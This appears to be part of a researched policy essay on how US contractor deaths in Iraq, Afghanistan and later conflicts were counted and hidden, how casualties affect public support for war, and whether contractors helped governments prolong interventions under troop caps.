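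Schooner told ProPublica that each of these contractor deaths would very probably have been a military death a generation earlier. That is likely for a truck driver on a supply run but less likely for an Iraqi interpreter, because no American unit had enough soldiers who spoke Arabic, and earlier armies also hired local workers. The number of soldiers' lives that contractors saved is therefore probably smaller than the number of contractors who died.

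The Labor Department built its database to handle claims, so it misses some deaths. A death enters the total only if someone files a claim. Many foreign workers' families did not know they could file, and some could not read the paperwork. The department's inspector general estimated that about 68 percent of employers failed to report injuries on time, and ProPublica found that companies with foreign workers often did not report deaths and injuries at all. The law also does not cover people who worked under grants instead of contracts. The database includes accidental deaths as well as those caused by an enemy. KBR, a large logistics contractor, attributed 87 of its 122 deaths in the Middle East up to July 2008 to hostile action and the rest to vehicle and workplace accidents. Military totals also include accidents, so this affects the comparison less than the missing claims do.

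Better reporting may also explain part of the increase over time. Labor officials eventually translated insurance information into Arabic and taught contractors about their rights, so more families may have filed claims in 2010 than in 2004 for the same number of deaths. In 2008 Congress ordered the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development to track contractor casualties themselves. The Pentagon set up a system that could do this, but companies did not routinely record deaths in it, and Congress's auditors judged the data unreliable.

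### Why the highest estimate is three times the official count

*The Growth of the "Camo Economy"* (Peltier, 2020) gives a much higher figure. The Costs of War project, a research group at Brown University, estimated that 7,950 contractors and 7,014 American troops had died in the post-9/11 wars as of November 2019. By this estimate, contractors account for more than half of the dead on the American side over the whole period, not only for a few months in 2010.

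| Period | Contractors | US troops | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2010 | more than 250 | 235 | Iraq and Afghanistan | Truthout |
| 2001 to June 2010 | 2,008 | 5,531 | Iraq and Afghanistan | Truthout |
| 2001 to 2011 | 2,655 | 6,323 | Iraq and Afghanistan | Schooner and Swan |
| 2001 to November 2019 | 7,950 (estimate) | 7,014 | All post-9/11 war zones | Peltier |

The extra eight years explain only part of the gap. Around 2010 and 2011, roughly 500 contractors a year were dying in the two countries. At that rate, the total would have reached about 6,600 by late 2019. The actual rate must have been much lower, because the United States withdrew most of its contractors during those years. The larger area does not explain much either, since about nine in ten of the deaths in the Labor Department's worldwide total as of early 2011 occurred in Iraq, Afghanistan and Kuwait.

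Most of the remaining gap is probably an allowance for unreported deaths, mainly among foreign workers, whose families were least likely to file claims. The Labor Department's total is therefore best read as a minimum, and the Costs of War figure as an estimate with a wide margin of error. Nobody knows to within a few thousand how many US contractors died, although the government can list its dead soldiers by name.

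### What newspaper readers saw

In The American Interest, Avant reported counting *New York Times* articles from the start of the Iraq war to the first quarter of 2007. For every article that mentioned contractors, security companies or mercenaries, 47 mentioned American troops. A similar count for a St. Louis newspaper gave 27 to one, according to Schooner and Swan. Avant's count includes the stories about the killing of four Blackwater guards in Fallujah in 2004 and contractors' involvement in the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, so coverage in an ordinary month was probably even more lopsided.

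Some imbalance is reasonable, because soldiers did most of the fighting and newspapers cover fighting. The count also includes every kind of mention, not just deaths. Althaus et al. (2014) found that *New York Times* coverage of five wars, from the First World War to Iraq, also gave little attention to American casualties and often played down the human cost. It gave even less attention to enemy and civilian deaths. A reader of the *Times* would therefore have had only a rough idea of how many soldiers were dying and almost no idea of how many contractors were.

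In interviews that Avant and Sigelman conducted for *Private Security and Democracy*, nine of ten people asked, without prompting, something like "is this true?" when they learned how the United States was using contractors in Iraq. They were also very surprised that many of the contractors were not American. Ten people are too few to represent a country, but it is hard to explain why nearly all of them reacted this way if the facts were widely known.

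The killings of contractors in Fallujah made headlines, and in February 2012 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on how the risks of war were shifting to contractors. But nobody had a duty to tell the public about contractors' deaths. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* (Johnson, Geva and Meier, 2019) notes that the United States does not report these deaths as official casualties and that the companies decide whether to disclose them.

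### Whether people would have cared

In a study funded by the National Science Foundation, Avant found that many Americans felt as much anger or sadness over dead contractors as over dead soldiers. Participants generally thought soldiers served out of patriotism and contractors worked for money, but most did not conclude that contractors were greedy. They assumed that anyone, especially a foreigner, who took a job in an unpopular American war must badly need the money. Avant suspects that this assumption explains their sympathy.

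This is the best evidence for Schooner and Swan's view, which Michaels doubts, that Americans lacked information about contractor deaths more than they lacked concern. But people can be sad about a death without thinking the war is wrong, and survey respondents who are asked about a dead contractor pay him more attention than a reader of the *Times* would.

Johnson and colleagues examined whether leaders can escape blame by hiring contractors. Participants in their survey experiment read about a failed mission to protect an American diplomat abroad, carried out by either regular troops or a private military company. Participants tended to think worse of the private company's performance, and the researchers concluded that this can increase the blame the public attaches to the government. The researchers expect voters to hold politicians accountable "directly or indirectly."

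This result counts against the idea that contractors protect leaders from political damage. If a failure becomes public, having used contractors may make matters worse for the government. But the experiment told participants that the mission had failed and who had carried it out. Governments benefit most from using contractors when the deaths happen one at a time in successful missions, and voters seldom hear about those deaths.

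*Do Soldiers Get a Say*, a study of France, Israel, Britain and the United States, found that support for a military operation depends significantly on whether people think the soldiers themselves favor it. Some of the experiments showed participants a news story and an interview with a soldier preparing to deploy. The researchers attribute the effect to two things: people expect willing soldiers to fight better, and they feel for soldiers whom the government sends into danger against their will. Contractors can quit, so the second concern should be weaker for them, and it would not arise for machines sent in place of soldiers. Even if the public knew about every contractor death, it might therefore mind those deaths somewhat less than soldiers' deaths.

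More information about deaths could even increase support for a war. WashU's *Death tolls spur pro-war stance, study finds* (2011) describes an experiment by the psychologist Lambert and his group. They first gave some participants everyday scenarios that primed them to dislike wasting past investments. Every participant then read about either war casualties or the weather and answered 25 questions about the war. Primed participants who read about casualties favored the war significantly more than the comparison group. They seem to want the deaths to have served a purpose.

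Leaders often appeal to this feeling when a war goes badly. The experiment could not show how many people think this way without a psychologist's prompting, so it is unclear how much the feeling affects Schooner and Swan's argument. But because of it, publishing the number of dead contractors would not reliably have turned people against the wars.

### Success, stakes and political leaders

Public opinion researchers have argued for decades about how much deaths affect support for war. The political scientist John Mueller compared polls with casualty figures for Korea and Vietnam in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) and found that support fell as casualties rose. In 2005 he argued that support for the Iraq war was following the same pattern. Many politicians took his work to mean that Americans will abandon any war once enough soldiers die.

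Other researchers think this goes too far. Eric Larson of the RAND Corporation, whose work Schooner and Swan rely on, found that support falls with casualties much faster in some wars than in others. He rejected both the belief that deaths make the public demand withdrawal and the belief that they make it demand escalation. He concluded that people tolerate more deaths when they think the stakes are high and success is likely. He also found that support drops quickly, even after a few deaths, when political leaders disagree about a war. Christopher Gelpi and his colleagues traced people's tolerance for casualties in Iraq to the beliefs that President Bush had been right to attack and that the United States would win. An article in Scientific American reaches a similar judgment, that expectations of victory matter more than the number of deaths, but warns that nearly all the research is correlational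 and that researchers have found conflicting patterns.

If these researchers are right, the use of contractors hid a death toll that mattered less to public support than Schooner and Swan assumed. Hidden deaths could still matter indirectly. If public support depends on whether leaders agree, it also depends on what gives leaders a reason to object, such as the deaths of constituents. Members of Congress who hear little about contractor deaths have less reason to break with the president, and without that disagreement the public gets no signal that something is wrong. A survey experiment that tells participants about the deaths directly would not detect this effect.

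### How much hidden deaths might be worth

Mueller's model allows a rough estimate of the direct effect. He found that support followed the logarithm of casualties, so each tenfold increase cost about the same number of percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 casualties did as much damage as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The figure usually attributed to him is about 15 points per tenfold increase. For this example, assume that it applies to deaths in the recent wars. If S is the percentage of people who support the war, D is the number of deaths they know about and *a* is a constant, then

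S = *a* − 15 × log₁₀(D)

Counting more deaths lowers support by 15 points times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old one. In the Costs of War figures, including contractors raises the total from about 7,000 dead soldiers to about 15,000 dead. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.33, so support falls by about 5 points. With the Labor Department's lower count of contractor deaths for 2001 to 2011, the total rises from 6,323 to 8,978, and support falls by about 2 points.

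Both results assume that Americans would give a dead contractor the same weight as a dead soldier. If they gave a contractor half the weight, the loss of support calculated from the Costs of War figures would be about 3 points. By Avant's account, Americans were a tenth of the contractors in Iraq. If they were also a tenth of the contractors killed, and the public counted only those deaths, the loss would be less than 1 point.

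Support for the Iraq war fell by far more than 5 points, so hidden contractor deaths cannot have been the main reason the war continued as long as it did. Five points could still decide a close vote in Congress or an election. Because support falls with the logarithm of deaths, leaving out contractor deaths could hide a much larger drop in a small war than in a large one. If 10 soldiers and 90 contractors die in an operation that the public knows little about, leaving out the contractors keeps support 15 points higher.

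The model has two weaknesses. Mueller's casualties included the wounded, so applying his slope to deaths assumes that deaths remain a steady fraction of casualties. Body armor and faster evacuation changed that fraction in Iraq and Afghanistan. Total casualties can also only rise during a war, so anything else that reduces support over time, such as boredom, rising costs or a lack of progress, will look like an effect of casualties in the data.

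For autonomous weapons, the main weakness of Mueller's model is that it has no value at zero deaths. As D approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so predicted support rises past 100 percent. Adding a small number to D avoids this, but the choice of number is a guess. With 1 added, the first death lowers predicted support by about 4.5 points. With 100 added, it lowers support by less than a tenth of a point. Polls from Korea and Vietnam cannot be used to choose between these numbers, because thousands of Americans died in both wars. The model can describe a war in which fewer soldiers die, but not one that a government fights only with machines.

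### Support when none of one's own soldiers die

Surveys about drone strikes provide better evidence for this case because researchers can ask people directly about attacks that put no American in danger. James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, recruited 1,248 Americans over the internet while Barack Obama was president. Each read one of four invented news stories about planned strikes on terrorist training camps in Yemen and rated their support for the strikes on a four-point scale.

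In the basic story, the military would use drones, the mission would probably succeed, and no civilians or American soldiers would die. The other three each changed one part. One described a raid with about 25 American military casualties, one a drone strike that would probably fail, and one a drone strike that would kill civilians.

The basic story received the most support, and each change to it lowered support by a statistically significant amount. The prospect of failure lowered support least. American casualties lowered it more, which fits the lost-check view, since drones made people noticeably more willing to use force. Civilian deaths lowered it most, which surprised Walsh.

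Gelpi and his colleagues, who think success matters most, claim only that even a few casualties make support collapse when people expect to lose. The small effect of failure doesn't contradict this, because a failed drone strike that kills no Americans gives people little to weigh against the chance of failure. If this is right, machines weaken two restraints on war, because voters see fewer American deaths and so have less reason to ask whether an attack will work.

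Walsh's participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so he warned against reading his averages as the views of the American public, but he thought the differences between the stories would be similar in a representative sample. The raid story changed both the casualties and the use of troops instead of drones, so some participants may have objected to sending troops at all. A single strike on a terrorist camp is also an easier case than a war that lasts for years.

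Like Walsh, Johns and Davies found in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* that people supported military action less when it killed more foreign civilians. They ran four survey experiments on representative samples in the United States and Britain. This gives supporters of regulation some hope, because a government that uses machines can still lose support if voters care about the people its weapons kill. But this restraint depends on voters learning about the deaths. Participants in these experiments were told about them, while Althaus and colleagues found that the *New York Times* covered civilian deaths even less than American ones.

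### The Pentagon's count in the Iran war

A government can also miscount its own soldiers. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Nick Turse wrote in *Casualty Cover-Up* on April 1 that Central Command had sent him a figure for wounded troops that was three days old and left out at least 15 people hurt in an attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia. A defense official called the command's handling of the numbers a "casualty cover-up."

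The best-documented dispute began in July. Fourteen American troops had died in the first phase of the war, before a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June. Fighting resumed on July 7, and four more soldiers died soon afterward, three of them in an Iranian attack on a base in Jordan. The total in the Pentagon's public database rose to 18 but was back to 14 a day later, which the Pentagon's spokesman blamed on a "temporary data disruption." On July 26, the four soldiers reappeared in a new category called "Overseas Operations," according to *Pentagon's official Iran war death toll no longer lists 4 troops killed* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC7 Los Angeles. President Donald Trump had meanwhile given the total as 18.

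ABC News' *Pentagon quietly updates how it categorizes Iran war casualties* (2026) offers a possible reason. The administration held that the original operation had ended in May and that the new fighting restarted the 60 days a president may wage war without approval from Congress. Separate categories for the dead fit that legal position. According to the article, dividing one war's casualties by phase is unprecedented. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, accused the Pentagon of "pretending there have been two Iran wars."

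In September, the *Washington Post* reported that at least 22 or 23 service members had died, while the database listed 18. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the report fake, according to The Dispute Index's *Is the Pentagon's public count of U.S. military deaths* (2026). Nieberg's *How the Pentagon counts — and leaves out — troops killed in war* (2026) quotes Joe Plenzler, a retired Marine spokesman, as saying that ordinary taxpayers only want to know how many people have died and been wounded since the war began. He thought the Pentagon had made itself hard to believe by dividing the answer into categories and periods without explanation.

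On October 9, the Pentagon added two deaths, raising the total to 21. One was Major Sorffly Davius of the New York Army National Guard, who had died on duty in Kuwait on March 6. *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* (Turse, 2026) reports that the military had first linked his death to a different operation. The correction was smaller than the gap the *Post* had described. After two more deaths, *Amid Iran conflict, 'non-hostile' deaths of 2 US airmen raise overseas toll* (Stassis, 2026) put the total at 23 in early November.

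None of these figures includes contractors. According to ABC News, the database records American military casualties, and the Pentagon compiles it from data the military services submit. Contractors don't belong to any service. If a Pentagon contractor had died beside the soldiers in Jordan, the death would appear, if anywhere, among the Labor Department's insurance claims.

The disputed numbers were small, but they matter under Mueller's logarithmic model. Assuming support falls 15 points with each tenfold rise in deaths, counting 14 deaths instead of 18 would raise it by about 1.6 points. That is close to the size of the effect of counting the Labor Department's 2,655 contractor deaths. In practice, the Pentagon probably gained nothing, because the change itself became news. The Associated Press described the war as unpopular with many Americans when only 18 had died, which fits the view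 that people judge a war by its prospects and purpose as well as its deaths.

The dispute weakens the claim that governments need contractors to hide a war's casualties, but it also shows why contractors' deaths are easier to hide. The Pentagon had already announced Davius's death in a press release, photographers had recorded the return of his body, and his division's commander had saluted him by name. Turse could therefore raise the case for six months, in ten articles and dozens of emails, until the Pentagon corrected the count. A reporter trying to do the same for a Nepali guard would first have to find out that he had died.

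### A study that would settle the question

Each existing experiment tests part of the argument. Avant measured feelings about dead contractors, Johnson and colleagues measured blame for a failed mission, and Walsh measured support for a proposed strike. Schooner and Swan's claim concerns support for a war already under way, among people who learn the full number of deaths. The closest match is *Non-Citizen Soldiers*, a study on the website of the Harvard Digital Lab for the Social Sciences. It examines how the public feels about using different types of soldier in American wars. Its organizers hope to explain the use of contractors and how it affects officials' ability to prolong a war.

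A decisive experiment would use a representative sample and describe a war that has lasted several years. One group would read that 7,000 American soldiers had died, a second that 7,000 soldiers and 8,000 contractors had died, and a third that 15,000 soldiers had died. All participants would then say whether the war should continue.

If Schooner and Swan are right, people who read about both soldiers and contractors will support the war about as little as those who read about 15,000 soldiers. If Michaels is right, people who read about both will support it almost as much as those who read about 7,000 soldiers. If Lambert's effect is common, support might rise with the number of deaths. Further versions could vary the contractors' nationality, the prospects of victory and whether leaders in Congress agree, to compare the effect of deaths with the effects of the factors that Larson and Gelpi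 emphasize.

The study should also include a war that the United States fights only with autonomous weapons and with no American deaths, and should vary how many foreign civilians the weapons kill. This would measure public support at zero American deaths, where Mueller's model gives no value. A similar version with remotely piloted drones would show whether people object to machines choosing targets or care only that their own soldiers are safe.

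Such a study would need about 1,600 people for each version to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, more than Walsh recruited for all four of his versions combined. A survey would also measure only people's reactions to a single reading. To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers could compare opinion in the hometowns of contractors who died with opinion in similar towns that were home to a soldier who died, or where nobody died. The Labor Department's totals do not include names, so researchers would have to find the contractors through obituaries, which exist mostly for American and British contractors.

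## Whether contractors helped governments keep interventions going

Governments have continued wars despite years of bad polls and have ended wars that few voters were thinking about, so opinion research alone is not enough to support the lost-check view. Its supporters also have to show that contractors let some government continue an intervention it would otherwise have ended or cut back.

### How contractors fill the gap under a troop cap

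Contractors could most obviously help a government keep an intervention going when there is a troop cap, a limit on how many military personnel the government may station in a country. Either Congress or the president may set the cap, and *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters 2021) gives examples of both. In the 1980s, Congress limited American forces in Europe while members argued that NATO allies should carry more of the burden. President Obama used caps to manage the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the later deployment to Iraq and Syria. The first Trump administration reportedly let the defense secretary set them.

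A troop cap reduces the number of soldiers but not the amount of work. Suppose a mission has 15,000 soldiers and the president caps it at 10,000. The commander can send home cooks, mechanics and guards, keep the combat troops, and hire 5,000 contractors to do the jobs of those who left. The official troop count falls by a third, though as many people are working on the war as before. Legislators and voters who judge the war by its troop numbers believe it is winding down, so they press the government less to end it.

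General John Nicholson, who led US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told senators in February 2017 that the military had to "substitute contractors for soldiers" to stay within its troop limits. Army aviation units took their helicopters and pilots to Afghanistan but left many of their mechanics at home, because contractors would do the maintenance. The House passed a provision to discourage such substitutions, but the Senate had no matching language, and negotiators settled for ordering the Pentagon to brief Congress on how it would avoid them.

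Commanders also had other ways to work within a troop cap. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that the military relied more on local partner forces. The Pentagon also left some soldiers out of its totals, including those on short missions. It began counting them in August 2017, which largely explains why the official number in Afghanistan rose from 8,300 to 11,100 within a quarter. A government can therefore understate a deployment without using contractors.

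The last step in the argument, that voters relax and the war goes on, is much harder to establish. Peltier argues that the camouflage that contractors provide reduces the pressure to end a conflict, though she adds that they may enable continual war without driving it. Mazzarino (2023), a cofounder of the Costs of War project, goes further in *The Unseen Soldiers of America's Privatized Wars*, writing that contractors prolonged the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Neither compares those wars with similar ones fought without contractors.

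### Colombia

Congress anticipated the problem in Colombia and capped contractors as well as troops. In 2000, it gave $1.3 billion to Plan Colombia to curb drug trafficking and the armed groups it funded. Senator Robert Byrd wanted to limit the number of Americans there to prevent "mission creep," the gradual growth of a small commitment into a large one, and other members had Vietnam in mind. The law allowed 500 military personnel and 300 civilian contractors. These limits applied each day, so officials across eight federal agencies had to coordinate who was in the country. According to *Personnel Cap In US Aid To Colombia A Concern*, a newspaper report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, a Pentagon official expected the embassy's deputy chief to work like an "air traffic controller," waving off some contractors while letting others in.

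The State Department found a way around the limit within a year. Congress had written the cap to cover "United States individual civilians," so the department counted only American citizens. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Pilots Hired to Boost U.S. Drug War* (2001) reports that the department told DynCorp, its largest contractor in Colombia, to hire up to 50 pilots from Guatemala, Peru, Colombia and elsewhere to fly Colombian soldiers into areas where guerrillas and paramilitaries protected the coca crop. More than 400 civilians were already working for contractors under the program. DynCorp employed 335 of them, and fewer than a third of those were Americans.

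The department had discussed counting the foreigners too, which one embassy official called "totally virtuous," but decided against it as it became clear that the program would have nearly 300 American contractors by December. Embassy officials said another reason for hiring foreign pilots was to reduce the risk that guerrillas would shoot down an American. Myles Frechette, a former ambassador to Colombia, had told a newspaper in December 2000 that it was "very handy" to have an outfit outside the armed forces, because nobody wanted to see American soldiers killed.

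An aide to Senator Patrick Leahy, a leading critic of the program, conceded that the State Department might be within the law. Representative Jan Schakowsky said most members had understood the cap to mean 300 people of any nationality. Many of the foreigners were Colombian secretaries and drivers, whom an American embassy would normally hire locally, and the department reasonably replied that without them the total would stay under 300 even with the foreign pilots included. DynCorp's director in Colombia also said that qualified Americans were scarce and that Latin American pilots spoke the language. Language mattered because poor Spanish among contract workers had contributed to an accident in Peru in April 2001, when the Peruvian military shot down a missionary plane and killed an American woman and her baby.

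In 2003, experts told The Christian Science Monitor, in *US's 'private army' grows*, that the United States still often hired Brazilians and Central Americans, who did not count toward the cap. By then the limits were 400 soldiers and 400 contractors, the same total as before but with 100 places moved from soldiers to contractors. In a January 2004 memo to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, *Legislation to Extend U.S. Personnel Cap in Colombia*, O'Connell warned that military and State Department needs were pushing against these limits. He proposed 800 military personnel and 600 contractors so that American forces could support a new Colombian offensive called Plan Patriota. Congress approved both numbers that October.

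Colombia is strong evidence that officials will look for a way around a cap, but weaker evidence that doing so prolongs an intervention. The workaround added at most a few hundred people. When the administration wanted a larger mission, it asked Congress openly and Congress agreed, which suggests that contractors had not been sustaining a program Congress wanted to stop. The escalation that members feared did not happen either. *US military presence in Colombia drops* (Begg, 2010) cites State Department data showing that US troops fell from 563 in 2007 to 294 in 2009, and contractors from 440 to 342. Both stayed well below the higher limits. Contractors left more slowly than soldiers and ended up outnumbering them, a pattern that reappeared on a far larger scale in Afghanistan.

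### Iraq from 2004 to 2014

The best-known example of the lost-check view is Avant's contrast between the contractor build-up in Iraq in spring 2004, which politicians hardly noticed, and the fierce debate over 20,000 extra troops in 2007. There was no cap on the number of soldiers in Iraq in 2004, but an election was approaching and the insurgency was growing. Nobody knows the exact size of the contractor build-up. According to The American Interest, Congress told the Pentagon to start counting private personnel only after the killings in Fallujah and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. In 2006, Central Command put the number of contractors at 100,000, a figure so round that Singer took it for a guess. A Pentagon census the next year found almost 180,000, and officials thought even that was low because it left out some of the largest companies and contractors working for other agencies.

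The timing supports Singer's account, since contractors arrived when President Bush had the most to lose by sending soldiers. Avant adds that contractors could lengthen wars by giving leaders a fallback when their plans fall short. She cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argues that leaders tend to underestimate the cost of interventions they favor. Without contractors, a leader who had planned badly would have to ask the public for more troops or scale down the mission.

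The debate of 2007 complicates the argument. Democrats had won control of Congress the previous November, partly because of Iraq, and in the spring they passed a war funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal. Bush vetoed it on May 1, and the 20,000 additional soldiers went. By that summer, there were about 165,600 American soldiers in Iraq. If a hostile Congress and an unhappy public couldn't stop a deployment that was front-page news, they might not have stopped the contractors even if they had known more about them. A debate in 2004, had there been one, could still have mattered, because Bush had not yet won a second term.

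Contractors also replaced some of the extra troops who went home. According to Peters, the number of soldiers in Iraq fell by about 18,700 between the summers of 2007 and 2008, while the number of Pentagon contractors rose by about 8,600. The official size of the war was shrinking, but the increase in contractors equaled nearly half of the reduction in troops. Many of these contractors were Iraqis doing jobs that American soldiers might never have done, so contractors probably replaced fewer soldiers than the figures suggest.

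That pattern did not last, and both numbers fell by roughly two-thirds over the next three years. The last American troops of the occupation left in December 2011, as required by an agreement Bush had signed in 2008. The number of Pentagon contractors dropped from about 52,600 in the summer of 2011 to 11,000 early in 2012 and 3,200 by the end of 2013. Tens of thousands of contractors, and the companies that profited from them, did not keep the American mission in Iraq going.

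After the Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, American soldiers returned to Iraq before most contractors did. At the end of that year, the United States had authorized up to 3,100 troops in Iraq but had only about 250 Pentagon contractors there. That number grew to about 2,600 by early 2016. This order suggests that the president decided to intervene and contractors followed to support the soldiers.

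Contractors can also draw a government further into a conflict. In December 2019, rockets fired by an Iranian-backed militia killed a contractor working as an interpreter on a base in Iraq. As Mazzarino recounts, President Trump soon ordered the strike that killed the commander of an elite Iranian military unit, and later declared that Iran had killed an American contractor and the United States had responded strongly. After a drone killed a maintenance contractor in Syria in March 2023, President Biden ordered air strikes on Iranian-allied forces. In both cases, a contractor's death was a public reason to use more force.

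### Afghanistan under a ceiling

The longest series of figures comes from Afghanistan. The figures through 2020 are from Peters and cover July to September of each year. The January 2021 figures are from *Troop levels are down, but US says over 18,000 contractors remain* (Lawrence, 2021), a report for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. The table counts only contractors working for the Pentagon, so it leaves out people hired by the State Department and the CIA.

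| Date | US troops | Pentagon contractors | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 76,500 | 109,564 | 1.4 |
| 2013 | 55,800 | 85,528 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 27,800 | 45,349 | 1.6 |
| 2015 | 9,100 | 30,211 | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 9,800 | 25,197 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 11,100 | 23,659 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | withheld | 25,239 | unknown |
| 2019 | withheld | 24,202 | unknown |
| 2020 | withheld | 22,562 | unknown |
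| January 2021 | 2,500 | more than 18,000 | more than 7 |

Between 2014 and 2015, the number of American soldiers in Afghanistan fell by two-thirds, but the combined number of soldiers and contractors fell by less than half. An American who followed only the troop count would have thought the war had shrunk much more than it had. The troop ceilings were real limits, too. In July 2016, Obama decided to keep about 8,400 troops there through the following January, and in early 2017 the official count was exactly 8,400.

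A rising ratio is not by itself a sign that contractors were replacing soldiers. A base needs generators, water and guards whether 500 or 5,000 soldiers live there, so some contracted work remains as the force shrinks. A simple formula can represent this, with a fixed number of contractors plus a further number for each soldier. If the figures for 2013 and 2016 are used to set the two values, C is the number of contractors and T is the number of troops, then

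C = 12,300 + 1.3 × T

The formula gives about 112,000 contractors for 2012 and 48,000 for 2014, close to the true figures of 109,564 and 45,349. We therefore don't need to assume that anyone was trying to evade a cap to explain most of the withdrawal. The formula predicts far too many contractors for the troop surge of 2010 and 2011. For 2015, the first full year of the smaller mission, it predicts about 24,000, which is 6,000 fewer than there were.

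Those 6,000 roughly indicate how much substitution the ceiling might have caused. If all of them were doing soldiers' jobs, the working force was about two-thirds larger than the official one. But some may have stayed only to close bases and ship equipment home, and by 2016 the surplus was gone. Peters is similarly cautious about Nicholson's testimony. The ratio clearly rose between 2012 and 2017, but Peters finds it difficult to tell whether the rise supports his claim.

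A stronger sign of substitution appears at the start of the withdrawal. Between the spring of 2011 and the spring of 2012, the number of troops fell from 98,900 to 85,600, while the number of private security contractors rose from about 15,300 to 28,700. Without contractors, soldiers guard the bases and convoys, and some are killed doing it. A year and a half later, though, the number of security contractors had also halved.

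Contractor numbers also rose when troop numbers did. After Trump approved a modest troop increase in August 2017, the number of contractors grew from about 23,700 to 30,600 by early 2019. The Pentagon had stopped publishing troop numbers by then, so it is impossible to calculate the ratio of contractors to troops. Withholding those numbers hid the size of the war more than using contractors could.

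The most plausible way contractors prolonged this war was by making it look cheap to continue. In February 2021, the Afghanistan Study Group, a panel that Congress had created, recommended keeping American troops there. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US government's watchdog for the war, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), summarizes the panel's case as a few thousand soldiers being a relatively cheap insurance policy. Keeping them there looked cheap partly because more than 18,000 contractors supported them. Staying would have been harder to defend if it had required 20,000 soldiers, although the panel might still have recommended it.

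### The withdrawal of 2021

Trump's February 2020 agreement with the Taliban required the contractors to leave along with the troops. This counts against the idea that contractors let presidents avoid ending a war, because if they did, Trump and Biden should have found it easy to bring the soldiers home and leave the work to companies.

Congress tried to slow the withdrawal through the annual defense bill for 2021, which restricted spending on cutting the force below 4,000 troops, and again below 2,000, until the Pentagon reported on the risks. The president could waive the requirement, and the force fell to 2,500 by mid-January as planned. Congress was trying to keep soldiers in the war, although Avant and Kant both expect legislators to restrain war.

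The contractors had even less influence. When Biden set September 11, 2021, as the deadline for leaving, the Pentagon had 16,832 of them in Afghanistan. In Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Afghan Exit Alarms Contractors Who Outnumber U.S. Troops*, David Berteau, head of a trade association of 400 government contractors, complained that the timetable was already too tight. The number fell by more than half in one quarter, to 7,795 by early June, according to a Pentagon census reposted by Your POC. The Department of Defense's *Contractor Support of U.S. Operations in the USCENTCOM Area of Responsibility* (2021) lists none after August 30. The Pentagon said most of the spring decline occurred because the military needed fewer contractors after Biden's announcement, and it brought out the rest to meet his date for ending the mission.

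The Afghan air force needed contractor support as much as the Americans did. SIGAR traces this dependence to the American decision to replace the air force's Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters with Black Hawks. The United States made the change partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea and a shortage of Russian spare parts. Afghan mechanics could already do most of the work on the Mi-17, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to maintain it entirely by themselves by 2019. The Black Hawk is more complex, and the switch pushed back the date when the air force could manage alone to 2030 at the earliest. In late 2020, Afghan mechanics were doing at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft.

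Officials knew that the Afghan air force could break down if the contractors left. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the public version of an earlier classified audit, concluded that Afghan air forces could not be sustained without continued American support. In March 2021, the American commander, General Austin Miller, warned that withdrawal could leave the Afghans without vital air support and maintenance. After June, the contractors could advise Afghan mechanics only remotely. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months. Soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition, and some of the wounded died because no helicopter could collect them. As Kabul was falling, many pilots flew their aircraft to neighboring countries, apparently to salvage what they could, according to Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air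 Force*.

The loss of the contractors was only one cause of the collapse. SIGAR also blames a sharp cut in American air strikes, which had reached 7,423 in 2019, as well as corruption, unpaid wages, President Ashraf Ghani's constant reshuffling of commanders, and the damage to morale from US negotiations with the Taliban that excluded him. These causes reinforced one another, so nobody can say how long the army would have lasted if it had kept its mechanics. The inspector general's final report, SIGAR (2026), attributes the quick collapse more broadly to the lack of a sustained American military presence, after nearly $90 billion in aid to the Afghan forces.

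These findings support both sides of the argument. Contractors did not stop two presidents from ending the war, but for years their work had hidden how far the Afghan army was from being able to fight alone. Ghani did not understand this until the last months, according to an official close to him. When his generals reported that they carried out 95 percent of their operations independently, he assumed that this included supplies, intelligence and maintenance. American officials had better information, but they too could point to Afghan units "in the lead" as a sign that the mission was working and deserved more time.

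David Barno, a retired general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, told SIGAR that contractors could not have stayed somewhere so dangerous without soldiers to protect them. If he is right, contractors can extend a military presence but cannot fully replace it. That would explain why contractor numbers fell along with troop numbers in both Iraq and Afghanistan. Autonomous weapons may not have this limit, because a long-range drone does not need a garrison near its target. The people who repair it still need a safe place to work, though.

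### Separating cause from coincidence

The United States fought two long wars at once with a small volunteer army, so it would have hired contractors even if no politician had wanted to hide anything. An army that cannot draft people has few ways to grow quickly, and a long war wears out the soldiers it has. In April 2007, for example, the Pentagon extended Army tours in Iraq and Afghanistan from 12 to 15 months. Contractors and long wars could therefore be correlated because long wars create a need for contractors, rather than because contractors prolong wars.

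Vietnam shows that a democracy can fight a long war without relying on contractors as heavily as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan. American ground troops, many of them draftees, fought in Vietnam for about eight years, and tens of thousands died. The length of the later wars is therefore not itself evidence that contractors prolonged them. Contractors may still have an effect, since Vietnam might have lasted even longer if the dead had been Nepali guards instead of Americans.

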